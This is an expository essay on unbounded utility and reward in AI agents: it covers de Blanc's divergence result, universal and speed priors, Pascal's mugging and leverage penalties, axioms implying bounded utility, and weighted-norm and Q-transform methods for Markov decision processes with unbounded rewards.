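Take the agent that submits a number to an unknown function, and suppose an algorithm can list every function in its class as f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on. One such class contains the functions that programs can compute using only loops whose length they know before starting. The designer can then calculate every payment and choose weights to match. Let M_n be the largest size of the utility that f_n gives on inputs up to n, and give f_n a weight proportional to

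2^-n / (1 + M_n)

For any input k, each hypothesis f_n with n ≥ k contributes at most a constant times 2^-n, and the finitely many earlier hypotheses contribute a finite amount, so the expected utility is finite. It stays finite as the agent learns, because updating on evidence that had probability P multiplies the expected absolute value of utility by at most 1/P.

If the designer used weights of 2^-n instead, this class would still contain the power towers, and the expectation could still diverge. Whatever the weights, no program can list every computable function, so the class omits some. If the true environment is among them, the agent gives it probability zero, and no observation can raise that probability.

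A milder change keeps every program but gives less weight to slow ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a speed prior for environments, in which a program of length ℓ has weight 2^-ℓ/s if it takes s computing steps to produce the history so far. Producing t percepts takes at least t steps, so no history of length t has a probability above 1/t. Every infinite percept sequence therefore has probability zero, which violates de Blanc's assumption about the prior.

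Even under the speed prior, the expected total reward can be infinite. A program that sends a reward of 1 at every step produces t percepts in computing time roughly proportional to t. The expected reward at step t is therefore at least a constant divided by t, so the undiscounted total is infinite, as it was under the universal prior. The speed prior also weakens the guarantees on what the agent can learn. The agent's estimates of its own policy's value become accurate on average if a computer can estimate the environment's probabilities in polynomial time and the agent's horizon stays bounded, but the thesis gives no such guarantee for environments whose probabilities take longer to estimate.

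### Utility that depends on the world

De Blanc suspects that his argument may extend to some utility functions that depend on the world instead of on percepts. It does extend to one such function, the number of happy people in existence. Suppose hypothesis W_n describes a world with n happy people that sends the agent exactly the percepts it has received so far. The weights of these worlds fall too slowly as n grows for expected utility to be finite, as they did for the environments that give a reward of 1 for n steps. If the n people in W_n come into existence only when the agent takes a certain action, the divergence also affects the comparison between actions.

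An agent with a 64-bit input channel and a fixed lifetime has only finitely many possible histories, so any utility function of its percepts is bounded. But infinitely many worlds could produce the same history, so if the agent's utility depends on the world itself, that utility may be unbounded. In the discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that, under his actual beliefs about the world, the expected number of happy people seems to diverge as the expected payoff does in the St. Petersburg game.

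Some world-dependent utility functions have finite expectations. An example is the share of people who are happy, but this function is bounded because it lies between 0 and 1.

### Utility equal to Kolmogorov complexity

De Blanc gives the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence as an example of an uncomputable utility function. He states without proof that this function is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility. Whether he is right depends on the prior.

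The complexity of an endless sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If environments are deterministic, as in de Blanc's model, and the policy is computable, a program can reproduce the percepts from the policy and the number i of the environment's program. Writing down i takes at most 2·log₂ i + 1 bits, and the policy and some fixed instructions take a further c bits.

De Blanc's example prior gives program i a weight proportional to 2^-i. Adding up over all programs gives

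Σ_i 2^-i · (2·log₂ i + 1 + c) ≈ 2.47 + c

This prior excludes programs that compute no valid environment. Rescaling the remaining weights multiplies the total by a finite number, so his claim is correct for this prior.

It fails for AIXI's prior. Let environment q_n send n zeros, then a 1, then zeros forever, whatever the agent does. The complexities of q_n and its percept sequence each differ from K(n) by at most a constant, so q_n contributes K(n) · 2^-K(n) to expected utility, apart from constants.

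To see that these contributions have an infinite sum, start with the distribution proportional to 1/(n · log₂² n) for n ≥ 2, which has a finite sum. The universal prior gives every n at least a fixed fraction of any such computable distribution, so

K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2·log₂ log₂ n + c

for some constant c. Since x · 2^-x falls as x grows, putting this upper limit in place of K(n) can only make the product smaller. For large n,

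K(n) · 2^-K(n) ≥ log₂ n · 2^-c / (n · log₂² n) = 2^-c / (n · log₂ n)

The sum of 1/(n · log₂ n) diverges, but very slowly. Extending the sum from values of n with up to 100 digits to values with up to 1,000 digits adds about 1.6, and so does extending it from 1,000 digits to 10,000.

*The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves a more general result by contradiction. Suppose the sum of K(s) · 2^-K(s) over all strings s were a finite number d. Dividing each term by d would give a distribution that a program could approximate from below, because estimates of K(s) only fall, and as they fall the product rises, at least for all but the simplest strings. The universal prior must then be at least some fixed fraction 1/c of this distribution, so K(s) could never exceed c·d. This is impossible because only finitely many strings have a complexity below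 any given limit.

The same proof works if a computable function f(K) replaces K, provided that f grows without limit and f(x) · 2^-x never increases once x is large. Taking the logarithm of the complexity, or the logarithm of the logarithm, therefore does not make expected utility finite.

However, an unbounded function of complexity can have a finite expectation. We can choose levels l_1, l_2, l_3 and so on, such that all hypotheses with a complexity of at least l_j have a total weight below 2^-j, and define utility as the number of levels that the complexity of the percepts reaches. Ignoring the constant that separates the complexity of the percepts from that of the environment, which wider spacing between levels can absorb, the expected utility is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. By Tadaki's theorem, no program can compute these levels. De Blanc is right that uncomputability can restore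 a finite expectation, but the utility function has to grow extremely slowly.

AIXI's class also contains random environments, which make his example fail. If an environment tosses a fair coin at every step, with probability 1 no program prints the resulting sequence. The sequence therefore has infinite complexity, so every policy has infinite expected utility.

### Agents that seek information

The sum of K · 2^-K also measures uncertainty. The entropy of a distribution p is Σ p · log₂(1/p), roughly the average number of bits it takes to identify an outcome. If p is 2^-K, then log₂(1/p) is K, so the entropy is this sum, which diverges. Tadaki concludes that every universal probability has infinite entropy. Under AIXI's prior, the expected number of bits needed to identify the environment is therefore infinite, although each environment takes only finitely many.

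This matters for agents that value information instead of reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent called KL-KSA that tries to gather as much information about its environment as possible. The paper shows that KL-KSA does not mistake noise for information and that it avoids traps it could not escape. The definition allows any countable class of environments and any prior, but the paper concentrates on the class of all computable random environments, with a prior based on the universal one.

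The expected information is

Σ_ν w(ν) · E_ν[log₂(ν(h) / ξ(h))]

where h is the future history. It is large when the percepts that a hypothesis predicts are much more probable under that hypothesis than under the mixture. If two equally likely hypotheses predict different percepts with certainty, for example, the agent gains one bit whichever is true.

Over an infinite lifetime without discounting, this agent has the same problem as one with unbounded utility. In environment q_n, the percepts eventually reveal n, and the agent gains about K(n) bits from learning it. The expected gain from all these environments together is infinite. Since their percepts don't depend on the agent's actions, every policy has this infinite value, including one that never explores.

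*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the value may not converge over an infinite lifetime, and suggests discounting or a prior with finite entropy as remedies. The paper itself uses a finite lifetime. An agent cannot expect to learn more bits than its percepts can carry, so with N possible percepts it expects at most m · log₂ N bits over m steps. An agent that receives a 0 or a 1 at each of 1,000 steps expects at most 1,000 bits, even though the prior's entropy is infinite. With discounting, the bound is log₂ N times the sum of the discount weights.

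Another option is a finite-entropy prior with weights proportional to 2^-K(ν)/K(ν)². Every hypothesis still has positive probability, but each adds only about 2^-K(ν)/K(ν) to the entropy, and the sum is finite. This does not help an agent with an unbounded computable utility function, because the prior still has a computable lower bound, so de Blanc's theorem still applies.

Many texts define information gained as the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it. Under a universal prior, this difference would be infinity minus infinity. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses this subtraction only when the initial entropy is finite. The formula above avoids the problem because it does not subtract entropies.

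The information an agent can gain in a single step has no upper limit. A percept with probability 2^-100 that settles which environment is true can give 100 bits. But it adds only 100 · 2^-100 bits to the expectation, and p · log₂(1/p) is never more than about 0.53 for any p. An unbounded quantity can therefore have a bounded expectation if it grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is its probability.

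### Penalising hypotheses with high stakes

How much information an agent gains depends on its beliefs, which keeps the average finite. Another proposal makes the agent's beliefs depend on the size of the payoffs. It arose from a problem in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff dominates an agent's choice, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007.

In Yudkowsky's essay *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside our universe to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100). If the promise were only a googol of lives, 10^100, the agent could reply that the story takes more than 332 bits to specify and so has a prior weight below 10^-100. For a googolplex, that reply would work only if the story took about a googol bits to specify, but the number has a very short description. Yudkowsky adds that the trouble goes beyond giving money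 to strangers, because expected utilities do not converge at all.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a further penalty, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If X people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an outcome, and up to ten such decisions to shape each person's fate, so a person picked at random has a chance of at most 100/X of being one of those few.

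Suppose the agent multiplies the weight w(ν) of each hypothesis by 100/X whenever X lives depend on its choice and X is above 100. If utility is the number of lives saved, then

w(ν) · (100/X) · X = 100 · w(ν)

so the average is at most 100 before rescaling, whatever the hypotheses promise.

This prior has no computable lower bound, for the same reason as the prior in the LessWrong discussion that divided each weight by utility. De Blanc's 2007 theorem implies that any other penalty that gives an unbounded computable utility function a finite expectation must also produce a prior with no computable lower bound.

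If the penalty depends on utility, two agents with the same evidence can disagree about facts because they want different things. Suppose a machine either saves a million lives when someone presses its button or does nothing, and the two hypotheses are equally likely before any penalty. A values the lives and divides the weight of the first hypothesis by a million. B does not care about them and applies no penalty. Both then see evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the machine works. A now gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the machine does not work, while B gives the same odds that it does. If a working machine would show a green light tomorrow and a broken one a red light, A would bet heavily on red and B on green.

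Adding a constant to every utility leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but it can change the penalty. If the agent divides each weight by 1 + |U|, a hypothesis with utility 999,999 starts out a million times less probable than an equally simple one with utility 0. After the designer adds a billion to both utilities, the first hypothesis is only 0.1 per cent less probable than the second. Hanson's version avoids this problem by counting people instead of utility, but it doesn't cover a promise of a googolplex of happy years for a single person unless it also counts years of life.

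A severe enough penalty also makes some facts impossible to learn. In Yudkowsky's story, the stranger tears a fiery hole in the sky to prove his powers. The agent still refuses to believe that it can save a googolplex of lives, because it would need about a googol bits of evidence and its senses deliver perhaps a million bits a second. Later a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The agent rejects them because, if they were true, humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people.

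The penalty is much milder for stakes on the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky estimates that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived may decide the fate of about 10^80 centuries of future life. The leverage penalty gives this a prior probability of roughly 10^-68, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome.

Paying also puts the agent in an odd position. If the stranger claims that X lives are at stake, the prior is 1/X, and the evidence favours the story by a factor L, then the expected number of lives saved is about (L/X) · X = L. The agent's decision therefore depends only on the strength of the evidence, not on how many lives the stranger mentions. If L is a billion and X is a googolplex, the agent pays the five dollars while believing that its chance of doing any good is a billion divided by a googolplex. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfactory, but he knows of no better prior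 than one with both a leverage penalty and a complexity penalty.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends such priors as the most promising way to justify refusing the stranger, but concedes that they would still lead an agent to take some long shots.

Christiano objects that a leverage penalty addresses the wrong hypotheses. If a world can contain X people whose fate depends on one of them, another world can contain X people in ordinary situations who all reason alike and so make the same choice. Nobody in that world has an unusual position, so Hanson's argument gives no reason to penalise it. But if the agent counts the effects of all the matching choices, X lives are still at stake, and the sum diverges again.

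### Axioms that imply a bound

The argument for a bound so far is that it keeps expected utility finite under every prior. A second kind of argument, based on preferences, is meant to show that an agent with unbounded utility must be inconsistent.

The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. The theorem does not require utility to be bounded, but it applies only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and an agent with infinitely many hypotheses faces lotteries with infinitely many.

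Leonard Savage's axioms also cover infinite lotteries. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Peter Fishburn later showed that these axioms imply bounded utility. One of the axioms requires that an agent not prefer act G to act F if it prefers F to every outcome G could produce.

Suppose utility has no upper bound. Let F be an act that gives a utility of about 2^k with probability 2^-k, like the button.

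- The agent prefers F to any fixed outcome c. If it replaced every outcome of F after the first N with the worst one, the result would still have an expected utility of at least N, which is more than the utility of c if N is large enough. F is at least as good as this reduced version.
- Let G be the same act with a slightly better outcome for k = 1. Another of Savage's axioms then makes G better than F, because G is better in some states that have positive probability and the same in all others.
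- Every outcome of G is a fixed outcome, so the agent prefers F to each of them. It therefore must not prefer G to F, which contradicts the previous step.

If utility is bounded, the agent no longer prefers F to every fixed outcome, and the contradiction disappears.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent has a utility function. Suppose there are prizes numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that for every n, a fair coin toss between prize 0 and prize n + 1 is better than getting prize n for certain. So each prize is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from prize 0. Let L be the lottery that gives prize n with probability 2^-(n+1).

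If we now replace each prize n in L with the coin toss between prize 0 and prize n + 1, every part of L improves, so the new lottery should be better. But the chance of prize n + 1 in the new lottery is half of 2^-(n+1), the same as in L. The remaining probability of 1/2 goes to prize 0, as before. The new lottery is therefore L itself, so L would have to be better than L.

This argument uses the principle that improving every part of an infinite mixture improves the whole. If there are also arbitrarily bad outcomes, it is enough to assume the weaker principle that a mixture of lotteries is worse than an outcome X if every lottery in it is worse than X, and better than X if every one is better. An example is a lottery over outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, where X is an outcome worth 0.

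| Outcome | Probability | Contribution | Paired with the next | Paired with the previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 (alone) |
| −3 | 1/4 | −0.75 | | |
| 9 | 1/8 | 1.13 | −0.56 | 0.38 |
| −27 | 1/16 | −1.69 | | |
| 81 | 1/32 | 2.53 | −1.27 | 0.84 |

If we pair each gain with the loss after it, every pair is worse than X, so the lottery must be worse than X. But if we pair each gain with the loss before it, every part is better than X, so the same lottery must be better than X.

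A possible reply is that an agent needs preferences only between the lotteries it could face. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post argues that the problem is utilities without a finite expectation, and that unbounded utility is acceptable if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. But he adds that under a universal prior, bounded functions seem to be the only computable ones with a finite expectation, as de Blanc's theorem implies. An agent with AIXI's beliefs cannot exclude the lotteries that cause the contradictions, because its ordinary options are such lotteries.

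### The costs of a bound

Yudkowsky objects to bounding utility because "the utility function is not up for grabs". He says that he loves life without any upper limit, and that proving such preferences awkward does not show he lacks them. Christiano calls bounded utility by far the easiest way out, but he also doubts that anyone can simply reject a preference they have.

Bounding utility requires preferences that can look extreme. Suppose an agent assigns n happy lives a utility of n/(n + 10^9), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The agent can keep the lives it has or gamble them for a larger number, ending up with none if it loses. However large the prize, its utility is less than 1, so the agent will prefer the gamble only if the chance of winning exceeds the utility of the lives it already has.

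| Lives the agent can keep | Utility | Chance of winning it requires, for any prize |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.091 | More than 9.1% |
| 10^9 | 0.5 | More than 50% |
| 10^10 | 0.909 | More than 90.9% |
| 10^12 | 0.999 | More than 99.9% |
| 10^15 | 0.999999 | More than 99.9999% |

An agent with 10^12 lives turns down a 99.8 per cent chance of 10^100 lives. For the same reason, it would rather remove a 0.2 per cent risk of losing everything than multiply the number of lives by any factor.

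Some refusal of this kind is hard to avoid, with or without a cap. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas study the problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, which Christiano compares with his own argument. Suppose an agent always accepts a 0.1 per cent relative cut in its chance of winning in return for a large enough increase in the prize. After 10,000 such trades, its chance has fallen from 100 per cent to about 0.0045 per cent. If its preferences are transitive, it prefers this small chance of the larger prize to the certain prize it started with, and further trades can make the chance arbitrarily small. To avoid this, the agent has to refuse one of the trades, however much the prize grows.

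A bound also makes the value of a life depend on how many other lives exist. With the utility function above, one more life adds about 250,000 times as much utility in a world of 10^9 lives as in a world of 10^12. If the agent thinks both populations are equally likely, nearly all the expected value of saving a life comes from the smaller world. The agent therefore has to estimate how many lives exist far away before it can weigh saving someone nearby against its other goals.

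Choosing the size of the bound is also difficult. In *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant objects that bounds are arbitrary and that Pascal's mugging still works if they are wide enough. Suppose the agent gives the stranger's promise a probability of 10^-15. The agent keeps its five dollars if the best possible outcome is worth 10^12 times as much, but hands them over if it is worth 10^18 times as much. Preferences between everyday outcomes do not determine which bound is right.

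Christiano is less worried by a large bound. An agent that could reach an enormous but bounded utility should try to make the best outcomes as probable as possible. He thinks this would usually mean keeping its options open and learning more about its situation, which is close to ordinary good sense. That seems right if the agent has better ways to reach a very good outcome than paying strangers, but the choice of bound is still arbitrary.

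### Ranking options without a finite expectation

An agent could keep unbounded utility and choose by a rule other than expected utility. Several such rules correctly rank the button that pays 2^k + 1 above the original one.

Stochastic dominance is the most cautious of them. Option A dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach any given level of utility, and more likely to reach some level. The better button dominates the original one. The rule also avoids Christiano's contradiction about the lottery L, because it depends only on the final probabilities of the prizes, which are the same in both descriptions of L. But under this rule, improving every part of an infinite mixture does not always improve the whole. A commenter on Christiano's post considers this a good tradeoff and cites work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

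But stochastic dominance leaves many options unranked. A guaranteed payment of 10 gives at least 10 with probability 1, while the original button does so with probability 1/8. The button also gives at least 16 with probability 1/8, which the guaranteed payment never does. Neither option dominates, so the agent cannot use the rule to choose between them. Under a universal prior, the agent would have to compare two policies at infinitely many payoff levels, and if their order reversed at even one level, neither would dominate.

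Another participant suggests choosing the option whose random samples look better. For the button, the average of a sample grows without limit as the sample gets larger, so an agent using this method still prefers the button to any guaranteed payment. If the payments are (−2)^k, the average never settles, because however many payments the agent has sampled, a later gain or loss will be large enough to move the average by any given amount.

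Number systems that include infinite quantities can distinguish an infinite utility from the same utility plus 1. Christiano says they remove none of his contradictions, which concern the order of preference rather than the numbers that represent it. A participant who favours such numbers agrees that they help compare worlds of infinite value but do not solve the problem of divergent lotteries.

An agent could also ignore every outcome whose probability is below some small threshold, such as 1 in 1,000. This leaves at most 1,000 outcomes, so the average is finite. But suppose a lottery has 2,000 equally likely tickets, each with a different prize worth at least a million dollars. Every prize has a probability of 1 in 2,000, so the agent ignores them all and prefers a guaranteed dollar. If all the prizes were identical, their combined probability would be 1 and the agent would choose the lottery.

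Christiano's most drastic suggestion for someone committed to unbounded utility is to stop describing uncertainty with probabilities and state preferences between uncertain situations directly. He does not say what would replace the usual theory. He also considers keeping probabilities but allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and finds this restriction hard to maintain over a lifetime. Each choice a person makes might have finitely many possible results, but there may be infinitely many choices they could one day face. The person's parents influence all of those choices by how they raise their child, so the parents' decisions would also have infinitely many possible outcomes.

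## Unbounded rewards in Markov decision processes and learning algorithms

An agent that considers every computable environment cannot have a finite expected utility if its utility function is computable and unbounded. Most research on reinforcement learning studies a much narrower class of environments, Markov decision processes, in which the current state contains everything the agent needs to know. Unbounded rewards are common in these processes. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2021) write in *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* that almost all the reward functions economists use in applications are unbounded. Expected reward can still be finite if something limits how fast rewards grow.

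### The Bellman equation

In a Markov decision process, the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a, with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent also receives a reward r(s, a). With geometric discounting from step 0, the value of a policy is the expectation of r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 and so on. The highest value available from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

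A simple way to solve the Bellman equation is to guess a value for every state, put the guess into the right side, and use the result as the next guess. The Bellman operator, B, turns each guess into the next.

Take two guesses, V and W, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. In state s, choose the action that is best under V. That action is also available under W, although it may not be the best one there. The reward is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

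B(V)(s) − B(W)(s) ≤ γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · (V(s′) − W(s′)) ≤ γ · d

Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction, so each application of B shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its old size. B is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly converges to a single solution. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calculates that cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 459 if γ is 0.99.

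Although the rewards cancel, the proof works only if the distance d is finite. If every reward lies between −R and R, every value lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so any bounded guess is a finite distance from the solution. Without a bound on rewards, the distance may be infinite, and multiplying it by γ does not make it smaller.

### Replacing the bound with a limit on growth

Suppose the state is a whole number, the reward equals the state, and at each step the agent can raise the state by 1 or leave it alone. If γ is 0.9, then

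V(s) ≤ s + 0.9 · (s + 1) + 0.81 · (s + 2) + … = 10s + 90

and an agent that always raises the state achieves this value. From state 0 it is 90, and from state 100 it is 1,090. The value is finite in every state, but no single number bounds it in all of them.

The Bellman equation now has other solutions. For any positive c, the function 10s + 90 + c · (10/9)^s satisfies it, because the extra term grows by a factor of 10/9 per step and discounting by 0.9 exactly cancels that growth. None of these solutions is the value of any policy. Ma and Stachurski (2019), in *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below*, warn of the same problem when rewards have no lower limit.

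The standard remedy is to divide the value of each state by a weight w(s) of at least 1 before comparing guesses. The largest value of |V(s)|/w(s) is the weighted supremum norm of V. Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, credits Lippman and Wessels with pioneering this approach. It requires two conditions, for every state and action:

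- The size of the reward is at most a fixed multiple of w(s).
- The expected weight of the next state is at most λ · w(s), where λ is a fixed number and γλ is less than 1.

The earlier proof then needs only one change. If the weighted difference between V and W is d, then V and W differ by at most d · w(s′) in state s′. After one application of B, they differ in state s by at most γ · d times the expected weight of the next state, which is at most γλ · d · w(s). The new weighted difference is therefore at most γλ · d.

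The choice of weight matters, as the example with γ = 0.9 shows:

| Weight w(s) | Smallest possible λ | γλ | Rounds that guarantee a 100-fold cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + 1 | 2 | 1.8 | No guarantee |
| s + 10 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 459 |
| s + 90 | 1.011 | 0.91 | 49 |

The first weight fails because it doubles when the state rises from 0 to 1. Every row uses the same sequence of guesses and differs only in how error is measured. The last two weights also exclude the false solutions, because (10/9)^s eventually outgrows any multiple of s + 10 or s + 90.

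The second condition limits only the average next weight, so it allows occasional large jumps in the state. But suppose the reward still equals the state, and the next state is 2^k with probability 2^-k, as in the St. Petersburg game. The expected reward is then infinite, so any weight large enough to satisfy the first condition has an infinite average at the next step and violates the second.

### Growth that outruns discounting

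If the reward at step t is 2^t, its discounted value is (2γ)^t. The total is 1/(1 − 2γ) when γ is below 1/2, which gives 5 for γ = 0.4 and 50 for γ = 0.49. At γ = 1/2 each step contributes 1, so the total is infinite, as it is for any larger γ.

An agent that knows how fast rewards grow can choose a discount factor γ small enough to keep the discounted total finite. Suppose the agent doesn't know the growth rate. Under hypothesis g, the reward at step t is g^t, and the agent gives positive probability to every whole number g. The discounted total is finite only if g is less than 1/γ. For any γ, infinitely many hypotheses have a larger g, and any one of them makes the expected reward infinite. Discounting the reward at step t by 1/t! would make the total finite for every g, but the total would still be infinite under a hypothesis where the reward at step t is t!.

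Nor is it enough that every hypothesis grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. Let hypothesis k have weight 2^-k and a growth rate of (1 − 2^-k)/γ. Its total discounted reward is

1 / (1 − γ · (1 − 2^-k)/γ) = 2^k

With γ = 0.9, the growth rates are about 0.56, 0.83, 0.97, 1.04 and so on, never reaching 1.12. Yet the hypotheses have the same values and weights as in the example of the button that pays 2^k, so the expected reward is infinite. The agent needs a single upper bound λ on the growth rates of all hypotheses, with γλ less than 1. For example, if no growth rate exceeds 1.1, no hypothesis has a value above 100, so the expected reward is finite.

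### Weaker conditions on growth

Toda considers a limit on the fastest growth too strict for many applications, and gives the example of an economy that alternates between expansions and recessions. Suppose the reward equals the state, γ is 0.9, and each step multiplies the state by 1.2 in an expansion and by 0.9 in a recession. If the weight is the state, γλ in an expansion is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which exceeds 1, so the standard condition fails.

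Toda's condition accounts for how often the economy changes phase. He builds a matrix in which the entry for each possible move between phases is the probability of the move times the discounted growth that goes with it. The value is finite if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. In this example, the spectral radius is the factor by which expected discounted rewards eventually grow or shrink at each step.

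| Chance of staying in the same phase | Spectral radius | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.945 | Finite |
| 0.8 | 0.972 | Finite |
| 0.9 | 1.004 | Infinite |

The economy spends half its time in each phase in all three rows. The results differ because growth compounds during long expansions. An agent unsure whether the chance of staying was 0.8 or 0.9 would therefore have an infinite expected reward.

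The standard condition also covers every action in every state, including actions that no sensible agent would take. In *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) impose it on only a few policies, including the best policy for the true process and the best policy for an approximate model of it. They study how much an agent loses by planning with the approximate model, as when engineers design a robot's gait in a simulator. Suppose the lowest possible cost from state s is 2s², and the policy from the simulator costs 2.1s². The largest difference over all states is infinite, so it is not a useful measure of the policy. Dividing the difference by the weight 1 + s² keeps it to at most 0.1.

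Gupta and Mahajan (2026), in *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs*, prove that a best policy exists without assuming that the Bellman operator is a contraction. Costs in their setting are never negative, and only a bounded region of states and actions has a cost below any given level. They also need some technical conditions on continuity and on the form of the value functions. Their main requirement is at least one stable policy, which can be of either of two kinds:

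- Under the first kind, the discounted expected weight of the state eventually shrinks.
- Under the second, the discounted expected cost shrinks to zero and a further condition (compactness) holds. Part of the state may then grow without limit, provided that it affects neither the cost nor the agent's actions.

Their running example has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In a one-dimensional case, let s be the state and a the action, with next state 2s + a, cost s² + a², and discount factor γ = 0.9. If the agent always chooses a = 0, the state doubles at every step. The discounted cost then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per step, so the total is infinite from any state except 0. Choosing a = −2s brings the state to 0 in one step for a total cost of 5s², so the lowest possible cost is at most 5s².

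Applied repeatedly to an initial estimate of 0, the Bellman operator gives s², then about 2.89s², 3.89s², 4.11s² and 4.15s². These estimates never decrease, and the stable policy gives an upper bound of 5s², so they converge. The limit is about 4.16s², which the agent achieves by choosing a = −1.58s.

The argument relies on the agent trying to avoid costs. One policy with a finite cost is enough to make the lowest cost finite, and the agent can ignore all the policies with infinite costs. With unbounded positive rewards, the agent would seek out policies with infinite value, so every policy's value would need to be finite. Even with costs, an agent like AIXI may not have a policy with a finite expected cost. De Blanc's theorem implies that it has none if its utility is computably unbounded from below.

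### Rewards with no lower limit

Many economic models use a utility of consumption, such as log c or −1/c, that falls without limit as consumption c approaches zero. Ma and colleagues note that weighted norms are hard to apply to such rewards. The first condition on the weight has to hold for every action, but an agent with any amount of wealth can choose to consume so little that its reward is lower than any fixed multiple of the weight.

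Rawat considers a growth model in which consuming c gives a reward of log c, and suggests the weight 1 + |log k|, where k is the capital stock. This weight matches the growth of the value function, but it does not bound the reward when consumption is close to zero. His simulation avoids this problem by restricting capital to 500 levels, which leaves finitely many possible rewards. With a discount factor of 0.96, solving the model takes 567 applications of the Bellman operator.

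The solution that Ma and colleagues propose, the Q-transform, leaves the model unchanged. It separates the current reward, which may be arbitrarily low, from the discounted expected value of everything after it. The Bellman equation becomes

g(s, a) = γ · E[ max_a′ { r(s′, a′) + g(s′, a′) } ]

where g is the discounted expected future value and s′ is the next state after action a in state s. If g is bounded, the ordinary contraction proof applies to it.

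Suppose an agent's utility from consuming c is −1/c, its income at each step is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. It can always spend at least its current income, which gives an expected utility of −0.75 per step. Its discounted future value is therefore at least −0.9 × 0.75/0.1 = −6.75, and at most 0 because utility is never positive. If the agent's wealth today is 0.01, its current utility is −100 or less, but its future value is still within these bounds, so the function g is bounded although the value function is not.

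The method requires the expected utility of the next income to be bounded below. Ma and Stachurski also show how to combine the method with a weight function when rewards are unbounded both above and below. Upward growth must then satisfy the usual limit, and the expected best reward at the next step must be bounded below.

### When the variance is unknown

Uncertainty about the spread of outcomes can make expected utility infinitely low. Suppose the logarithm of a payoff has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The expected payoff is e^(σ²/2), which is finite for every variance. Under hypothesis k, let the variance be 2k, which makes the expected payoff e^k, and let the hypothesis have prior weight proportional to 1/k².

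Now suppose the agent observes the logarithms of 16 payoffs. Under a hypothesis with a large variance, the probability density of each observation is roughly proportional to 1/√k. The joint density of all 16 observations is then roughly proportional to 1/k^8, so the posterior weight falls as 1/k^10.

| k | Relative weight 1/k^10 | Expected payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
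| 10 | 10^-10 | 22,026 | 0.000002 |
| 36 | 2.7 × 10^-16 | 4.3 × 10^15 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^-17 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 53,000 |
| 100 | 10^-20 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^23 |

The weights omit a constant and a factor that approaches 1 as k grows. The contributions shrink at first, then grow without limit. With n observations the weight falls as a higher power of k, but e^k grows faster than any power of k, so no finite amount of data makes the expected payoff finite.

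Each hypothesis has a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. The agent's predictive distribution, which averages these distributions over the unknown variance, has heavy tails, meaning that its density falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. With the standard continuous prior for the variance, it is Student's t distribution.

Bounding utility from above does not avoid the problem. If the payoff is the agent's consumption c and its utility is −1/c, very small payoffs make expected utility diverge to minus infinity. Expected logarithmic utility is finite here, because it depends only on the average logarithm of the payoff. The econometrician John Geweke described this fragility of expected utility in 2001. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied similar reasoning to catastrophic climate change, where the unknown spread of possible outcomes can dominate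 a cost-benefit calculation.

The expected payoff is infinite with prior weights of 2^-k, but about 19 with weights proportional to 3^-k. Both priors make large variances very improbable, and no finite set of observations can change whether the expected payoff is finite.

### What learning guarantees assume

Researchers use bandit problems to study how quickly an agent can learn which of several slot machines pays best. They usually measure this by regret, the expected total payout from always playing the best machine minus the agent's expected total. Regret only makes sense if every machine has a finite average payout.

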